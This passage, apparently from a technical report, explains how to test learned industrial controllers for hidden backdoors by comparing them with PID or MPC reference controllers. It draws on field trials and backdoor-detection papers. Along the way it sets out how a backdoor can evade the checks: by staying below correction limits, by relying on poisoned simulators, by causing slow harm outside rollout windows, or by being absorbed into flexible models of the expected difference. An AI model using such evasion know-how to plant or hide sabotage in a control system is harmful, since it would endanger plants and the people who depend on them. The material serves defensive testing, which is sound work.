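The subtraction must keep the sign of the difference, as an invented tank example shows. Pump speeds and explained differences are percentages of full speed.

| Plant state | Reference | Learned controller | Explained difference | Raw divergence | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m., normal | 20 | 80 | +55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
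| Noon, trigger present | 40 | 90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 a.m., trigger present | 20 | 0 | +55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A search for the largest raw divergence returns the normal night, while a search for the largest remaining divergence returns the last row. In that row, the backdoor stops the pump when cheap electricity is a reason to run it. The raw divergence is only 0.20 because the reference controller was already running the pump slowly.

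The new problem is still a mixed-integer linear program if linear constraints and binary variables can describe $g$. Schwan and colleagues prove that functions of this type can be combined freely and can appear in the objective. A set of straight-line pieces for different hours and levels qualifies, as does a second MPC controller that accounts for the electricity price, though each addition increases the solving time. The choice of $g$ needs care because a flexible function fitted to the learned controller's actions could also absorb the backdoor.

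The solver returns only one state at a time. To find other candidate regions, the tester can divide the box by hour and tank level and solve each part separately. This narrows the limits $L$ and $U$, which tends to speed up the solver. The software that Li and colleagues describe also accepts conditional statements, such as "if it is daytime, the remaining divergence is below 0.2". It either proves the statement, returns a state that violates it, or runs out of time.

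## How far and why a sound learned controller departs from its reference

Subtracting the explained part of a difference works only if someone knows the legitimate reasons and how large a difference each can cause.

### The objection from intended difference

The main objection to the method is that a learned controller has to diverge from the PID loop to improve on it. Two controllers that send the same actions in the same plant states produce the same water level, wear and electricity bill. All of the learned controller's savings therefore come from states in which the two disagree, so a test that counts disagreements will tend to give the worst results to the controllers that save the most.

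Operators often use reinforcement learning because engineers cannot work out the best actions themselves. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) make this point about the cooling plants of large buildings in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Near-optimal rules for these plants are very hard to write because there are so many possible combinations of setpoints and the best one depends so much on weather and load. If engineers could explain every useful difference in advance, they could have put it into the rules. A sound learned controller will therefore produce some divergences that nobody can explain at first sight, so the lack of an immediate explanation does not show that a controller has a backdoor.

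The objection does not apply to networks that copy a slow controller, because they are useful even if they never diverge from it. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives fast evaluation and constant computing time as the core reasons for training a network to imitate MPC. For all other learned controllers, the tester has to know where legitimate differences come from.

### Legitimate sources of divergence

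One reason a sound learned controller departs from its reference is that it receives information the reference does not. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to run three air compressors in a tool factory. The network receives the tank pressure and a forecast of air demand, with up to five values at five-second intervals. A controller that receives only the pressure cannot start a compressor before the pressure falls, so the two will diverge just before demand rises. In a simulation of one representative day, based on factory data, the network kept the pressure lower on average than the installed controller and used about 4 per cent less energy. One day is weak evidence for the size of the saving. The installed controller's logic is proprietary, so a tester with only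 the factory's records could not determine what it would do in states missing from those records.

The plant's nonlinear behaviour also makes a sound controller depart from its reference. Bezold and colleagues held the pressure constant and raised the forecast demand step by step. The network's command rose smoothly with a single variable-speed compressor, but with three compressors it jumped wherever another machine had to start. A fixed-speed compressor is either on or off, so if two controllers start it at slightly different levels of demand, the scaled action gap is 1 between those levels and 0 on either side. A narrow region of disagreement with steep edges is therefore not suspicious in itself, although a trigger region may look the same.

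Bezold and colleagues also measured how strongly each input affects the commands, averaged over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest effect, and the compressors' current output had little. These averages help explain ordinary divergences, but they do not rule out a trigger in the compressor readings, because 800 random states would probably miss a rare trigger.

Controllers may also have different objectives. In the house in Indiana, on a very cold day, the learned controller let the rooms cool to save energy. The MPC controller stayed closer to the occupants' preferences, which were 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* attributes the difference to the weight each controller gives to comfort, which engineers can change. A tester can check this explanation by giving both controllers the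 same weight and repeating the comparison.

Planning ahead has a similar effect. When a controller fills the tank at night, a comparison of single actions shows the extra pumping but not the later saving.

### The commercial cooling trials

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane, found several of these differences in real buildings. Their learned controller read 50 values every five minutes and chose twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of chillers. The controller and Trane's rules ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months at each of two sites. Comparing only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, the team found savings of 9 per cent on a university campus and 13 per cent in a mixed-use commercial building, even though Trane had tuned its rules beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*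 (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting roll-out. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a later system in a working data centre.

Some of the savings came from the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The rules kept its temperature setpoint fixed, while the learned controller set it lower on average. The towers then used more power, which would have looked wasteful to an engineer who checked only the towers, but the chillers' power use fell by more, so the total fell.

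A faulty sensor caused a less obvious difference. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, but the sensor inside one chiller read 2 degrees higher than the sensor used to check this limit. A chiller set to 45 therefore delivered water at 43. The learned controller set it to 47, which gave exactly 45. Chiller setpoints can range from 40 to 52, so the gap from a reference that commands 45 is 2/12, or 0.17. The learned controller's command appears to break the limit, and a reviewer has to compare the two sensors to see why it is correct.

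The controller also differed from the rules for reasons unrelated to efficiency. In 5 per cent of its decisions, it tried a promising but uncertain action to collect data. At 288 decisions a day, about 14 actions a day may differ from the rules for this reason alone. The team also retrained the network every day, so a tester's findings would apply only to that day's version.

### Divergence in every state

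A learned controller can be sound even if it differs from its reference by half an actuator's range in every state. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with delayed effects and conflicting goals. A controller has to bring the output to 70 while limiting energy use and wear. It sets three actions, velocity, gain and shift, each between −1 and 1. The PID controller adjusted only the velocity and left gain and shift at 0. The best learned controller held the gain at −1 and the shift at +1. On both actuators, the two controllers therefore differ by 1 out of a range of 2, a scaled action gap of 0.5 in every state.

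Gu and colleagues then fixed gain and shift at these values, retuned the PID controller and let it adjust the velocity. Its total reward rose from −291.56 to −203.46, a 30 per cent smaller penalty, and roughly matched the best learned controller's −204.92. The whole benefit of learning therefore came from these two constants. This is also a good way to test an explanation, because a difference that improves the reference controller when adopted has a legitimate use.

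The same experiments show how much divergence can come from training error. Gu and colleagues trained each of three algorithms 50 times from scratch. With two of them, the runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. One failed controller drove the output to 100 instead of 70, so it would diverge strongly from any sensible reference even though nobody had tampered with it. Good networks also make smaller errors, such as the converter network whose divergence reached 0.24.

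### A divergence that helped only in simulation

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. The plant is a heating network in a research factory in Darmstadt, with a gas boiler, a heat storage tank and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the learned controller switches each heat source off or to one of two setpoints, and sets the storage to charge, discharge or stay idle.

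The learned controller kept the storage always active, often switching between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. The rules run the plant very differently, and whenever they would have started the second unit, the gap on its on/off command was 1, the largest possible. The results depended on where the comparison took place.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
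|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time per start (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller did better than the rule-based one on everything except wear in simulation, but only on emissions in the real plant. Three days in the plant are too few to settle which is better, and the two controllers started with different storage temperatures. The learned controller's efficiency was almost the same in simulation and in the plant, while the rule-based controller's was five percentage points higher in the plant. Either the simulator underestimated the rule-based controller's efficiency, or conditions on those three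 days happened to suit it.

A tester with only the simulator would have accepted the divergence as a saving, but the plant data alone would have shown a large difference with no clear benefit, which a backdoor might also produce. A divergence without benefit need not come from a backdoor, however, and Lademann and colleagues give ordinary reasons for this one: the controller received no forecasts, the reward may not have encouraged long-term savings enough, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gave too little weight to the future. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, for example, a saving one day (480 steps) ahead would count for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one.

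They also warn that operators may be reluctant to accept a controller whose behavior differs from the familiar rules, even if it performs well. An operator's unease about a pattern is therefore weak evidence of a trigger. Comparing the learned controller with a second reference would help more. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* reports that researchers have also run this plant under MPC and under a market-based controller, in which software agents bid for energy. If the MPC controller also leaves the second unit idle in the same conditions, the learned controller's behavior is easier to defend.

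### When the reference is the faulty controller

The objection so far assumes that the learned controller is the better one. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, tested that assumption on nine simulated systems, including a water tank, a steam condenser, a chemical reactor and several driving assistants. Each system came with a classical controller, and they trained learned controllers to replace it. They ran both types on 100 random input signals per system and checked up to five properties: strict safety limits, deviation from the target, steadiness, recovery from disturbances, and whether the controller does anything useful.

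The classical controllers met the strict safety limits as well as the learned ones or better in seven of the nine systems. In the other two, the water tank and the steam condenser, the PID controllers briefly overshot their targets and broke the limits, while the learned controllers did not overshoot.

The team then used four search algorithms to look for inputs that made a controller violate the safety limits, with 30 attempts per algorithm and up to 300 simulations per attempt. For the water tank, every attempt succeeded against the PID controller, after 6 to 21 simulations on average, and none succeeded against the two learned controllers. For an automatic parking system, every attempt succeeded against both learned controllers in the first simulation, and none succeeded against the MPC controller.

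Song and colleagues compared outcomes rather than individual commands, so their results do not show how large the divergences were. But they show that the size of a divergence does not indicate which controller is at fault. For the water tank, a tester who treated the PID output as correct would have blamed the better controller.

The results also varied between learned controllers for the same task. In a lane-keeping system, each search algorithm broke three of the four learned controllers in at least 28 of 30 attempts, but never broke the fourth. Evidence that one learned controller is sound therefore does not show that another, trained for the same plant with a different algorithm, is sound too.

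### Estimating how much learning could gain

A large divergence is easier to excuse when the reference leaves much room for improvement, but MPC may leave little. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) compared controllers for home energy systems and found that learned controllers, like rule-based ones, led to significantly higher electricity costs than MPC. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) propose a test that estimates the room for improvement from a model of the plant and measured data, before anyone trains a network.

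Their test first asks how much better MPC would be if it knew everything that the model leaves out. From the data, it estimates how large the disturbances can be, then simulates many runs with random disturbances of that size. An ordinary MPC controller plans as if there were no disturbances, while an "oracle" MPC controller knows them all in advance. If their costs in a run are $c_{\text{nom}}$ and $c_*$, the knowledge advantage is the average over all runs

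$$\kappa = \operatorname{mean}\left(1-\frac{c_*}{c_{\text{nom}}}\right)$$

If the ordinary controller has a cost of 100 and the oracle has a cost of 90, the run contributes 0.1. When $\kappa$ is close to 0, even perfect knowledge would hardly help, so the test ends.

When $\kappa$ is large, the second part tests whether a network could learn the missing knowledge by measuring how strongly the model's prediction errors depend on the plant state and the action. Errors that are pure noise depend on neither, so a network could learn nothing from them. If the measured dependence is $c$, and chance alone would rarely produce more than $q$, the learnability is $(c-q)/(1-q)$, or 0 if $c$ is below $q$.

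Schulte and colleagues checked the predictions by training two types of learned controller on each of five simulated problems, five times each. The table gives the average cost of the better type.

| Problem | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | Cost with MPC | Cost with learning | Learned controllers that beat MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, noise in the speed | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
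| Pole on a cart, noise in all readings | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Pole on a cart, unmodelled friction and bumps | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.003 | not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drone near the ground | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

The test was right in all five cases. In the reactor, perfect knowledge would have saved only 0.3 per cent on average, because the process is slow enough for MPC to correct its model's errors. If a learned controller with the same goal diverged widely from MPC in this reactor, its supplier could hardly justify the difference as a saving.

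A simple calculation shows how the possible saving limits the divergence. Suppose the cost of an action $u$, as a share of the actuator's range, rises with the square of its distance from the best action $u^*$:

$$J(u)=J^*+\tfrac12 h\,(u-u^*)^2$$

If the reference could save at most $G$, its action lies within $\sqrt{2G/h}$ of the best one. A learned controller saves something only if its action is closer still, so the two can differ by less than

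$$\lvert\pi-\rho\rvert < 2\sqrt{2G/h}$$

For example, suppose a mistake of half the pump's range raises the cost by 25 per cent, so $h$ is 200. If $G$ is 1 per cent, a useful divergence must be smaller than 0.2, and a divergence of 0.5 would raise the cost by at least 15 per cent.

The limit disappears when the choice of action barely affects the cost. If the same mistake costs only 1 per cent, $h$ is 8, and a controller could diverge by almost 1 and still save money. Running either of two identical pumps costs the same, but the divergence between two controllers that choose different pumps is 1. So when little can be saved, a large divergence is suspicious only where the wrong action would be expensive.

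The screening test has other limits in this role. It assumes that both controllers minimise the same cost, so it cannot assess a learned controller that follows electricity prices if the MPC controller ignores them. It measures the room for improvement over MPC, and a PID loop may leave far more. The knowledge advantage is an average, so it can hide large savings in a few states. A high score does not justify a divergence, because, as Schulte and colleagues stress, it means only that learning may help. Estimating the disturbances took 1 hour and 12 minutes for a system with eight outputs and more than two hours for one with ten, and a cooling plant may have dozens.

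### What a raw count can tell

The simplest result of a comparison is the number of tested states where the divergence exceeds the threshold. Its value depends on what the learned controller is for.

The count is most informative for a network that imitates its reference, because training error is then the only legitimate source of divergence. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) describes a network that replaced an MPC controller too slow for its one-millisecond deadline. The average error in the motor torque was 0.093 per cent, and 97.99 per cent of 35,000 test runs succeeded, which leaves about 700 runs to examine. If the designers certified a maximum error, as Alsmeier and colleagues did, a single divergence above that maximum shows that the certificate does not hold for the installed network.

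A residual controller adds a learned correction to the output of a classical one. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of engine control units, describes the correction as a small change to an action that is already mostly right. If the reference is the same classical controller with the same memory, the divergence is the size of the correction. If the design limits corrections to 5 per cent of the actuator's range, the count of divergences above 0.05 should be zero, and one exception proves that the software does not match its description. The count would not reveal a backdoor that stays below the limit, such as one that adds 3 per cent to the pump speed.

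Some networks only tune a PID loop. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes agents that train on many simulated processes to quickly tune controllers for new ones. For these networks, a count of divergent commands can be misleadingly low. Suppose a backdoor raises the tank's proportional gain from 100 to 300 per cent per metre. At the target level, the proportional term is zero with either gain, so the commands agree. When the level is 0.2 metres too low, the term gives 20 per cent of pump speed with the lower gain and 60 per cent with the higher, a gap of 0.4. Most logged states are close to the target, so the tester should compare the gains as well as the commands.

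The number of divergent states is least informative for a free-standing controller with its own objective. Suppose a sound one diverges from its reference in 30 per cent of 100,000 randomly chosen states, or about 30,000. A backdoor that acts in 3 of every 10,000 states would add at most about 30. Chance alone changes the count by about 145 from one random sample to the next, so the total cannot reveal the backdoor. To find those 30 states, the tester has to look at the reasons for individual divergences.

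## Deciding whether a divergence is explained

A comparison may return thousands of plant states with a large divergence, and every one of them may be legitimate. The tester can sort them in five steps, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Set aside the states in which the reference controller is outside its design range.
2. Predict the difference from its known legitimate causes and keep only what the prediction misses, which is called the residual.
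3. Run the simulated plant from the same state under both controllers and compare the costs.
4. Compare the learned controller with other policies that the owner has trained independently in a trusted simulator.
5. Examine the shape of the region where the remaining divergences lie.

Whatever survives all five steps counts as unexplained divergence.

### The reference controller's design range

Every classical controller has conditions in which its output is a poor reference. For example, a PID loop tuned for levels between 2 and 3.5 metres may respond badly at 0.5 metres. The tester should list such states separately, like those in which an MPC problem has no solution, and compare the learned controller's output in them with a second reference. The tester should not delete them, because an attacker who knows the tuned range could place the trigger just outside it.

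The tester should write down the range in which the reference is reliable before looking at any divergences. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to call the reference unreliable wherever the two controllers disagree. The range should also cover only the signals that the reference reads. Suppose a forged signal gives the water temperature as 90 degrees in a tank with an ordinary level. The combination is impossible, but a PID loop that reads only the level is still within its range, and its command is still sensible. A range check on the whole plant state would discard the states in which a forged trigger acts.

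### Modelling the legitimate difference

In the search for the worst case, the solver subtracted an explained difference $g$ before maximising. A tester can obtain $g$ from data. For many states from a trusted period, the tester records the signed difference between the two commands and fits a simple formula that predicts it from the legitimate causes $z$, such as the electricity price and the demand forecast. For one actuator, with everything as a share of its range, the residual is

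$$r(s)=\frac{\pi(s)-\rho(s)}{u^{\max}-u^{\min}}-g\big(z(s)\big)$$

Suppose the fit shows that the learned controller runs the pump faster by 0.05 of its range for every cent the electricity price is below 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents, the formula predicts a difference of +0.50. If the actual difference is +0.55, the residual is only 0.05.

This step needs three separate sets of data: one to fit the formula, one to set the threshold for the residuals and one to test. A formula usually matches the data it was fitted to better than new data, so a threshold based on the first set would likely be too low and cause false alarms.

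A formula that is too flexible will fit the backdoor too. Suppose the trigger occurs in 3 of the 1,000 states in the fitting data and adds 0.5 each time. If $g$ is a single average, those three states change it by only 0.0015, and their residuals stay close to 0.5. If $g$ instead copies the difference from the most similar recorded state, it will reproduce the backdoor's action whenever the trigger returns, and the residual will be zero. A large neural network can do the same. Restricting the inputs also helps, since a formula that receives only price and forecast cannot represent a trigger in the chlorine reading. The safest $g$ does not use the learned controller's actions at all. For example, it could be the difference between an MPC controller that accounts for the electricity price and a PID loop that ignores it.

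Verbal explanations are just as flexible, because an experienced engineer can think of a plausible reason for almost any command. A tester can guard against this by checking whether the reason also holds in related states. If cheap electricity explains the pumping at 2 a.m., then moving the cheap hours to 4 a.m. in the input should move the pumping too. Software testers call such an expected link between two inputs and their outputs a metamorphic relation. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) applied such relations to policies for PAC-Man and simulated highway driving. Their program extracts rules from a policy, such as "go north if there is food to the north and no wall", extends them to related situations, such as the other directions, and then makes the policy follow the extended rules. If the reward rises,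 the policy had learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in similar ones. A plant tester could use the same procedure to distinguish a controller's general behavior from an exception that occurs in only one situation.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes the published method closest to residual modelling and tests it on seven games. The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, to runs from a clean environment. The uncertainty is higher for combinations of state and action unlike those in the runs, so the method flags steps with high uncertainty. It needs no access to the network's weights. Its average score was 0.856 for triggers in the agent's observations and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's moves. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step looks more suspicious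 than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

Guo and Huang also show that the uncertainty for ordinary steps shrinks towards zero as clean data accumulates. This holds only for steps that resemble the clean data. A burst main would also differ from the clean data, so in a plant the method would flag rare emergencies along with triggers. A residual, by contrast, can be small even in a rare state if the known causes predict the difference there.

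### Comparing costs by rollout

The third step measures what a divergence costs. Let $\ell(s,u)$ be the cost of taking action $u$ in state $s$ for one step, which is never negative, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The reference controller's cost-to-go from state $s$ is

$$J_\rho(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\ell\big(s_k,\rho(s_k)\big)\Big],\qquad s_0=s$$

and $J_\pi(s)$ is the same sum for the learned controller. Here the state includes the reference controller's memory, which keeps updating whichever controller runs the plant. Otherwise a PID loop might take over with an outdated integrator value and jolt the pump, and the cost of the jolt would count against the learned controller.

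The whole-run difference is $J_\pi(s)-J_\rho(s)$. It is negative if the learned controller is cheaper from this state onward. The one-action test asks a narrower question. The simulated plant takes the learned controller's action once, which leads to a new state $s'$, and the reference controller does everything after that. The difference from using the reference throughout is

$$A(s)=\ell\big(s,\pi(s)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_\rho(s')\big]-J_\rho(s)$$

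In a simplified tank system, meeting the town's demand takes 400 kilowatt-hours of pumping every hour, and the pump can use up to 500. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour before 7 a.m. and 20 cents afterwards. The reference controller brings the level back to its target within each hour, so it pumps less whenever the tank holds extra water. The learned controller instead fills the tank before the price rises.

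| Hour | Learned controller | Reference in the same state | Divergence | One-action difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 500 kWh | 400 kWh | 0.2 | €0 |
| 5 a.m. | 500 kWh | 300 kWh | 0.4 | €0 |
| 6 a.m. | 500 kWh | 200 kWh | 0.6 | −€30 |
| 7 a.m. | 100 kWh | 100 kWh | 0 | €0 |

At 4 a.m., the learned controller's extra 100 kilowatt-hours cost €10. The reference controller then takes over and uses 100 kilowatt-hours less at 5 a.m., at the same price, so the extra pumping saves nothing. At 6 a.m., the extra 300 kilowatt-hours cost €30 but avoid €60 of pumping at 7 a.m. Over all four hours, the learned controller spends €170 and the reference controller spends €200.

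The one-action differences add up to the same €30 saving, and this is true in general:

$$J_\pi(s_0)-J_\rho(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k A(s_k)\Big]$$

where $s_0, s_1, \dots$ are the states that the learned controller passes through. Each term adds the reference's cost-to-go from the next state, and the following term subtracts it again. Only the learned controller's own costs and $-J_\rho(s_0)$ remain, provided that costs have an upper limit and $\gamma$ is below 1. The whole-run difference therefore gives the total, and the one-action test shows which actions contributed to it.

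A legitimate action can fail the one-action test. Suppose starting a second chiller costs €50 and running it saves €20 an hour. If the reference controller would switch it off after an hour, starting it loses €30 in the one-action test. But if the learned controller keeps it running for six hours, the whole run saves a net €70. The tester should therefore follow up a failed one-action test with a whole run before calling the action harmful.

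### A guarantee from single actions

If no single learned action raises the reference's cost-to-go in any state, the learned controller is nowhere worse than the reference. In symbols, if $A(s)\le 0$ for every $s$, then $J_\pi(s)\le J_\rho(s)$ for every $s$. This is the policy improvement theorem, and the proof is short. The assumption means that

$$J_\rho(s_0)\ \ge\ \ell\big(s_0,\pi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_\rho(s_1)\big]$$

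The same inequality holds at $s_1$, so we can use it to replace $J_\rho(s_1)$ on the right, then $J_\rho(s_2)$, and so on. After $n$ replacements, the right-hand side is the sum of the learned controller's first $n$ costs plus $\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[J_\rho(s_n)]$. This last term cannot be negative, so $J_\rho(s_0)$ is at least the sum of the first $n$ costs for every $n$, and therefore at least the total over all steps, $J_\pi(s_0)$.

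The lecture slides *DP 2* give the theorem for rewards, with the inequalities reversed. Control engineers normally use the theorem to build better controllers. In the rollout algorithm of *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a program tries each possible action once, lets a simple base controller finish each run, and picks the action with the lowest total cost. From any state, the resulting controller's cost is no higher than the base controller's. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2021) extends this to arbitrary sets of states and actions and notes that the improvement is often dramatic. A much lower cost than a PID loop's is therefore not suspicious in itself, since looking one action ahead can achieve it.

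The theorem also implies that if a backdoor gives the learned controller a higher cost from some state, at least one action on the way must fail the one-action test. A tester who checks the state where that action occurs will find it. But the guarantee requires checking every state, and a tester can check only a sample. It also covers only what the cost function measures. If $\ell$ includes electricity but not wear, a backdoor that ruins the pump can pass.

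The tester has to allow a small tolerance for noise. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) simulated an overseer who accepts any action whose value is close enough to that of the best one. A strict overseer objected to actions that were only slightly worse than the best, and a lenient one accepted so much that few problem states remained. By the sum above, if each action may add as much as $\varepsilon$ of harm, the whole run may add as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a tolerance of €1 per action allows total harm of up to €100.

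The damage from a backdoor often builds up gradually, so a plant tester needs to examine whole runs as well as single actions. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that start to lose a two-player game after the opponent makes a particular series of moves. The agents' total reward showed the damage clearly only after about 40 steps, and the first step revealed almost nothing. The paper's detector therefore waits 50 steps before it classifies an agent.

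### How a rollout can clear a backdoor

A rollout is reliable only if its simulator is. In the poisoned simulators that Rathbun and colleagues describe, the attacker's action is the best one in triggered states, so the backdoor would look like a saving in a rollout. Checking the simulator against the plant's logs doesn't solve this, because a poisoned simulator can be accurate in every normal state. The owner needs a separate model. A water balance of a few lines is enough for a tank, but a model of a chemical reactor may take months to build.

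A simulator built in good faith can also give misleading results. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) stresses that the improvement guarantee depends on perfect knowledge of how the system evolves. If the simulator may misjudge each controller's cost by up to 5 per cent, a computed saving of 8 per cent could actually be a small loss. Such errors occurred with the heating network in Darmstadt, where a clear saving in simulation disappeared in the real plant.

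Harm may also come after the rollout ends. The backdoor that adds 3 per cent to the pump speed needs about 17 hours to overfill the tank, so a 12-hour rollout would show only a slightly larger electricity bill. Discounting makes this worse because it gives late harm little weight. The tester can reduce this problem by letting the reference controller take over at the end and counting costs until the plant has settled. The final cost then includes the effort of bringing a nearly full tank back to its target. If the two runs still end in different states, the tester should extend them or record the result as undecided.

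*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) points out that policies based on shortened rollouts do not always improve on the simple policy they start from, although the known counterexamples are artificial and apparently rare. Their rarity is less reassuring here because an attacker can create such a case on purpose. Corrosion that takes two years to cause a leak will not show up within any practical rollout horizon. The cost function has to include such slow damage directly, for example as a penalty for each hour above a certain chlorine concentration.

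A real saving can also hide a planted loss. Suppose the learned controller in the tank example also opens a flush valve at 8 a.m. when a trigger is present, and wastes water that took 60 kilowatt-hours to pump. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the loss is €12. The whole run still saves €18, so a tester who looks only at the total will accept it. The one-action differences reveal the loss, because they are −€30 at 6 a.m. and +€12 at 8 a.m.

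If the saving and the loss occur in the same action, the tester can split the action by actuator. In one run, the simulated plant takes the learned command for the valve and the reference commands for everything else. In another, it takes the learned command only for the pump. This works less well when two actuators have to move together, such as a burner and its air supply, because changing only one of them is harmful anyway.

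### Checking stability and searching for harm

For some plants, a single simulated step can replace the long rollout. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controller is stable. This function is a measure $V$ of the plant's distance from its target that decreases at every step. For a linear plant, it has the form $V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px$ for a suitable matrix $P$. Zhang, Song and colleagues use this to test training programs in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*. They generate 20 random linear systems for which a stable controller and its function $V$ are known, and reward the training program for reducing $V$. They then put each trained controller into 800 random states and count how often $V$ decreases after one step. If $V$ too often fails to decrease for too many controllers, the program probably contains a bug.

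They tried this on 112 versions of three training programs, half of them with deliberate or historical bugs. Averaged over 15 threshold settings, 75.2 per cent of the verdicts were correct. When the test reported a bug, it was right 94.6 per cent of the time, but it found only 55.7 per cent of the buggy versions. Three human judges looking at recorded runs were right in half of the cases, no better than chance. The strictest setting found 45 of the 56 buggy versions but also wrongly flagged all 15 correct versions of one program.

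The test evaluates the software that trains controllers, so it would not find a backdoor in a finished network. A plant tester can still use its calculation. If the reference controller has a known function $V$, the tester can check whether $V$ also falls after the learned controller's action. This suits plants that have to stay at a fixed target, but not a tank that is filled according to the electricity price. With $V=(\text{level}-3)^2$, filling the tank from 3 to 3.2 metres at night raises $V$ from 0 to 0.04, although the action is legitimate.

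*Plan2Cleanse* looks directly for input sequences that cause harm. It tries many of them on a simulated copy of the system, concentrating on those that lower the agent's reward most and extending them step by step. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also used in programs that play Go. A sequence counts as a trigger only if replaying it reliably causes the bad behaviour. The researchers tested it on robots racing against an opponent, and on a simulated mobile phone network in which a controller assigns phones to base stations and sets their power. The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 simulated runs.

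| System | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search reported no triggers in clean agents. The phone network is the most relevant case for plants because its controller reads measurements and sets continuous power levels. Random search found a trigger for the four-legged robot in more than half of the attempts, so the robot result provides little evidence about small trigger regions. The paper acknowledges that the search can miss rare triggers. Like any other rollout, the search also needs a trustworthy simulator.

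For a plant, the program would search over sequences of false sensor readings. A frozen level sensor will cause trouble under almost any controller, so low performance alone is a poor criterion. Scoring each sequence by how much more it lowers the learned controller's performance than the reference's would be better. This search also avoids the main weakness of maximising divergence, since the score doesn't reward staying in states where the learned controller differs from the reference and saves money.

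### Losing to another controller

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that states in which an agent does worse than a rival are common even when nobody has tampered with the agent, so finding such states in a learned controller does not by itself indicate a backdoor. The paper's program, DELTA, first tests an agent for crashes and records everything it does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, from these recordings alone. It starts both agents from the same states and reports every case in which the challenger earns more reward. The table gives averages over five two-hour searches.

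| Task | Average reward, tested agent | Average reward, challenger | Cases in which the challenger earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 105.6 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752.0 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450.0 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,738.8 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543.2 |

The search found an average of 2,518 cases per task in which the challenger beat the tested agent, 50.2 per cent more than the best of three other search programs found with the same challengers. The tested agents performed well, with success rates between 93 and 99 per cent. In Acrobot, the challenger was slightly worse than the tested agent on average but still won in 5,450 cases. Losing to a rival in thousands of states is therefore normal for a sound controller and does not show that it has a backdoor.

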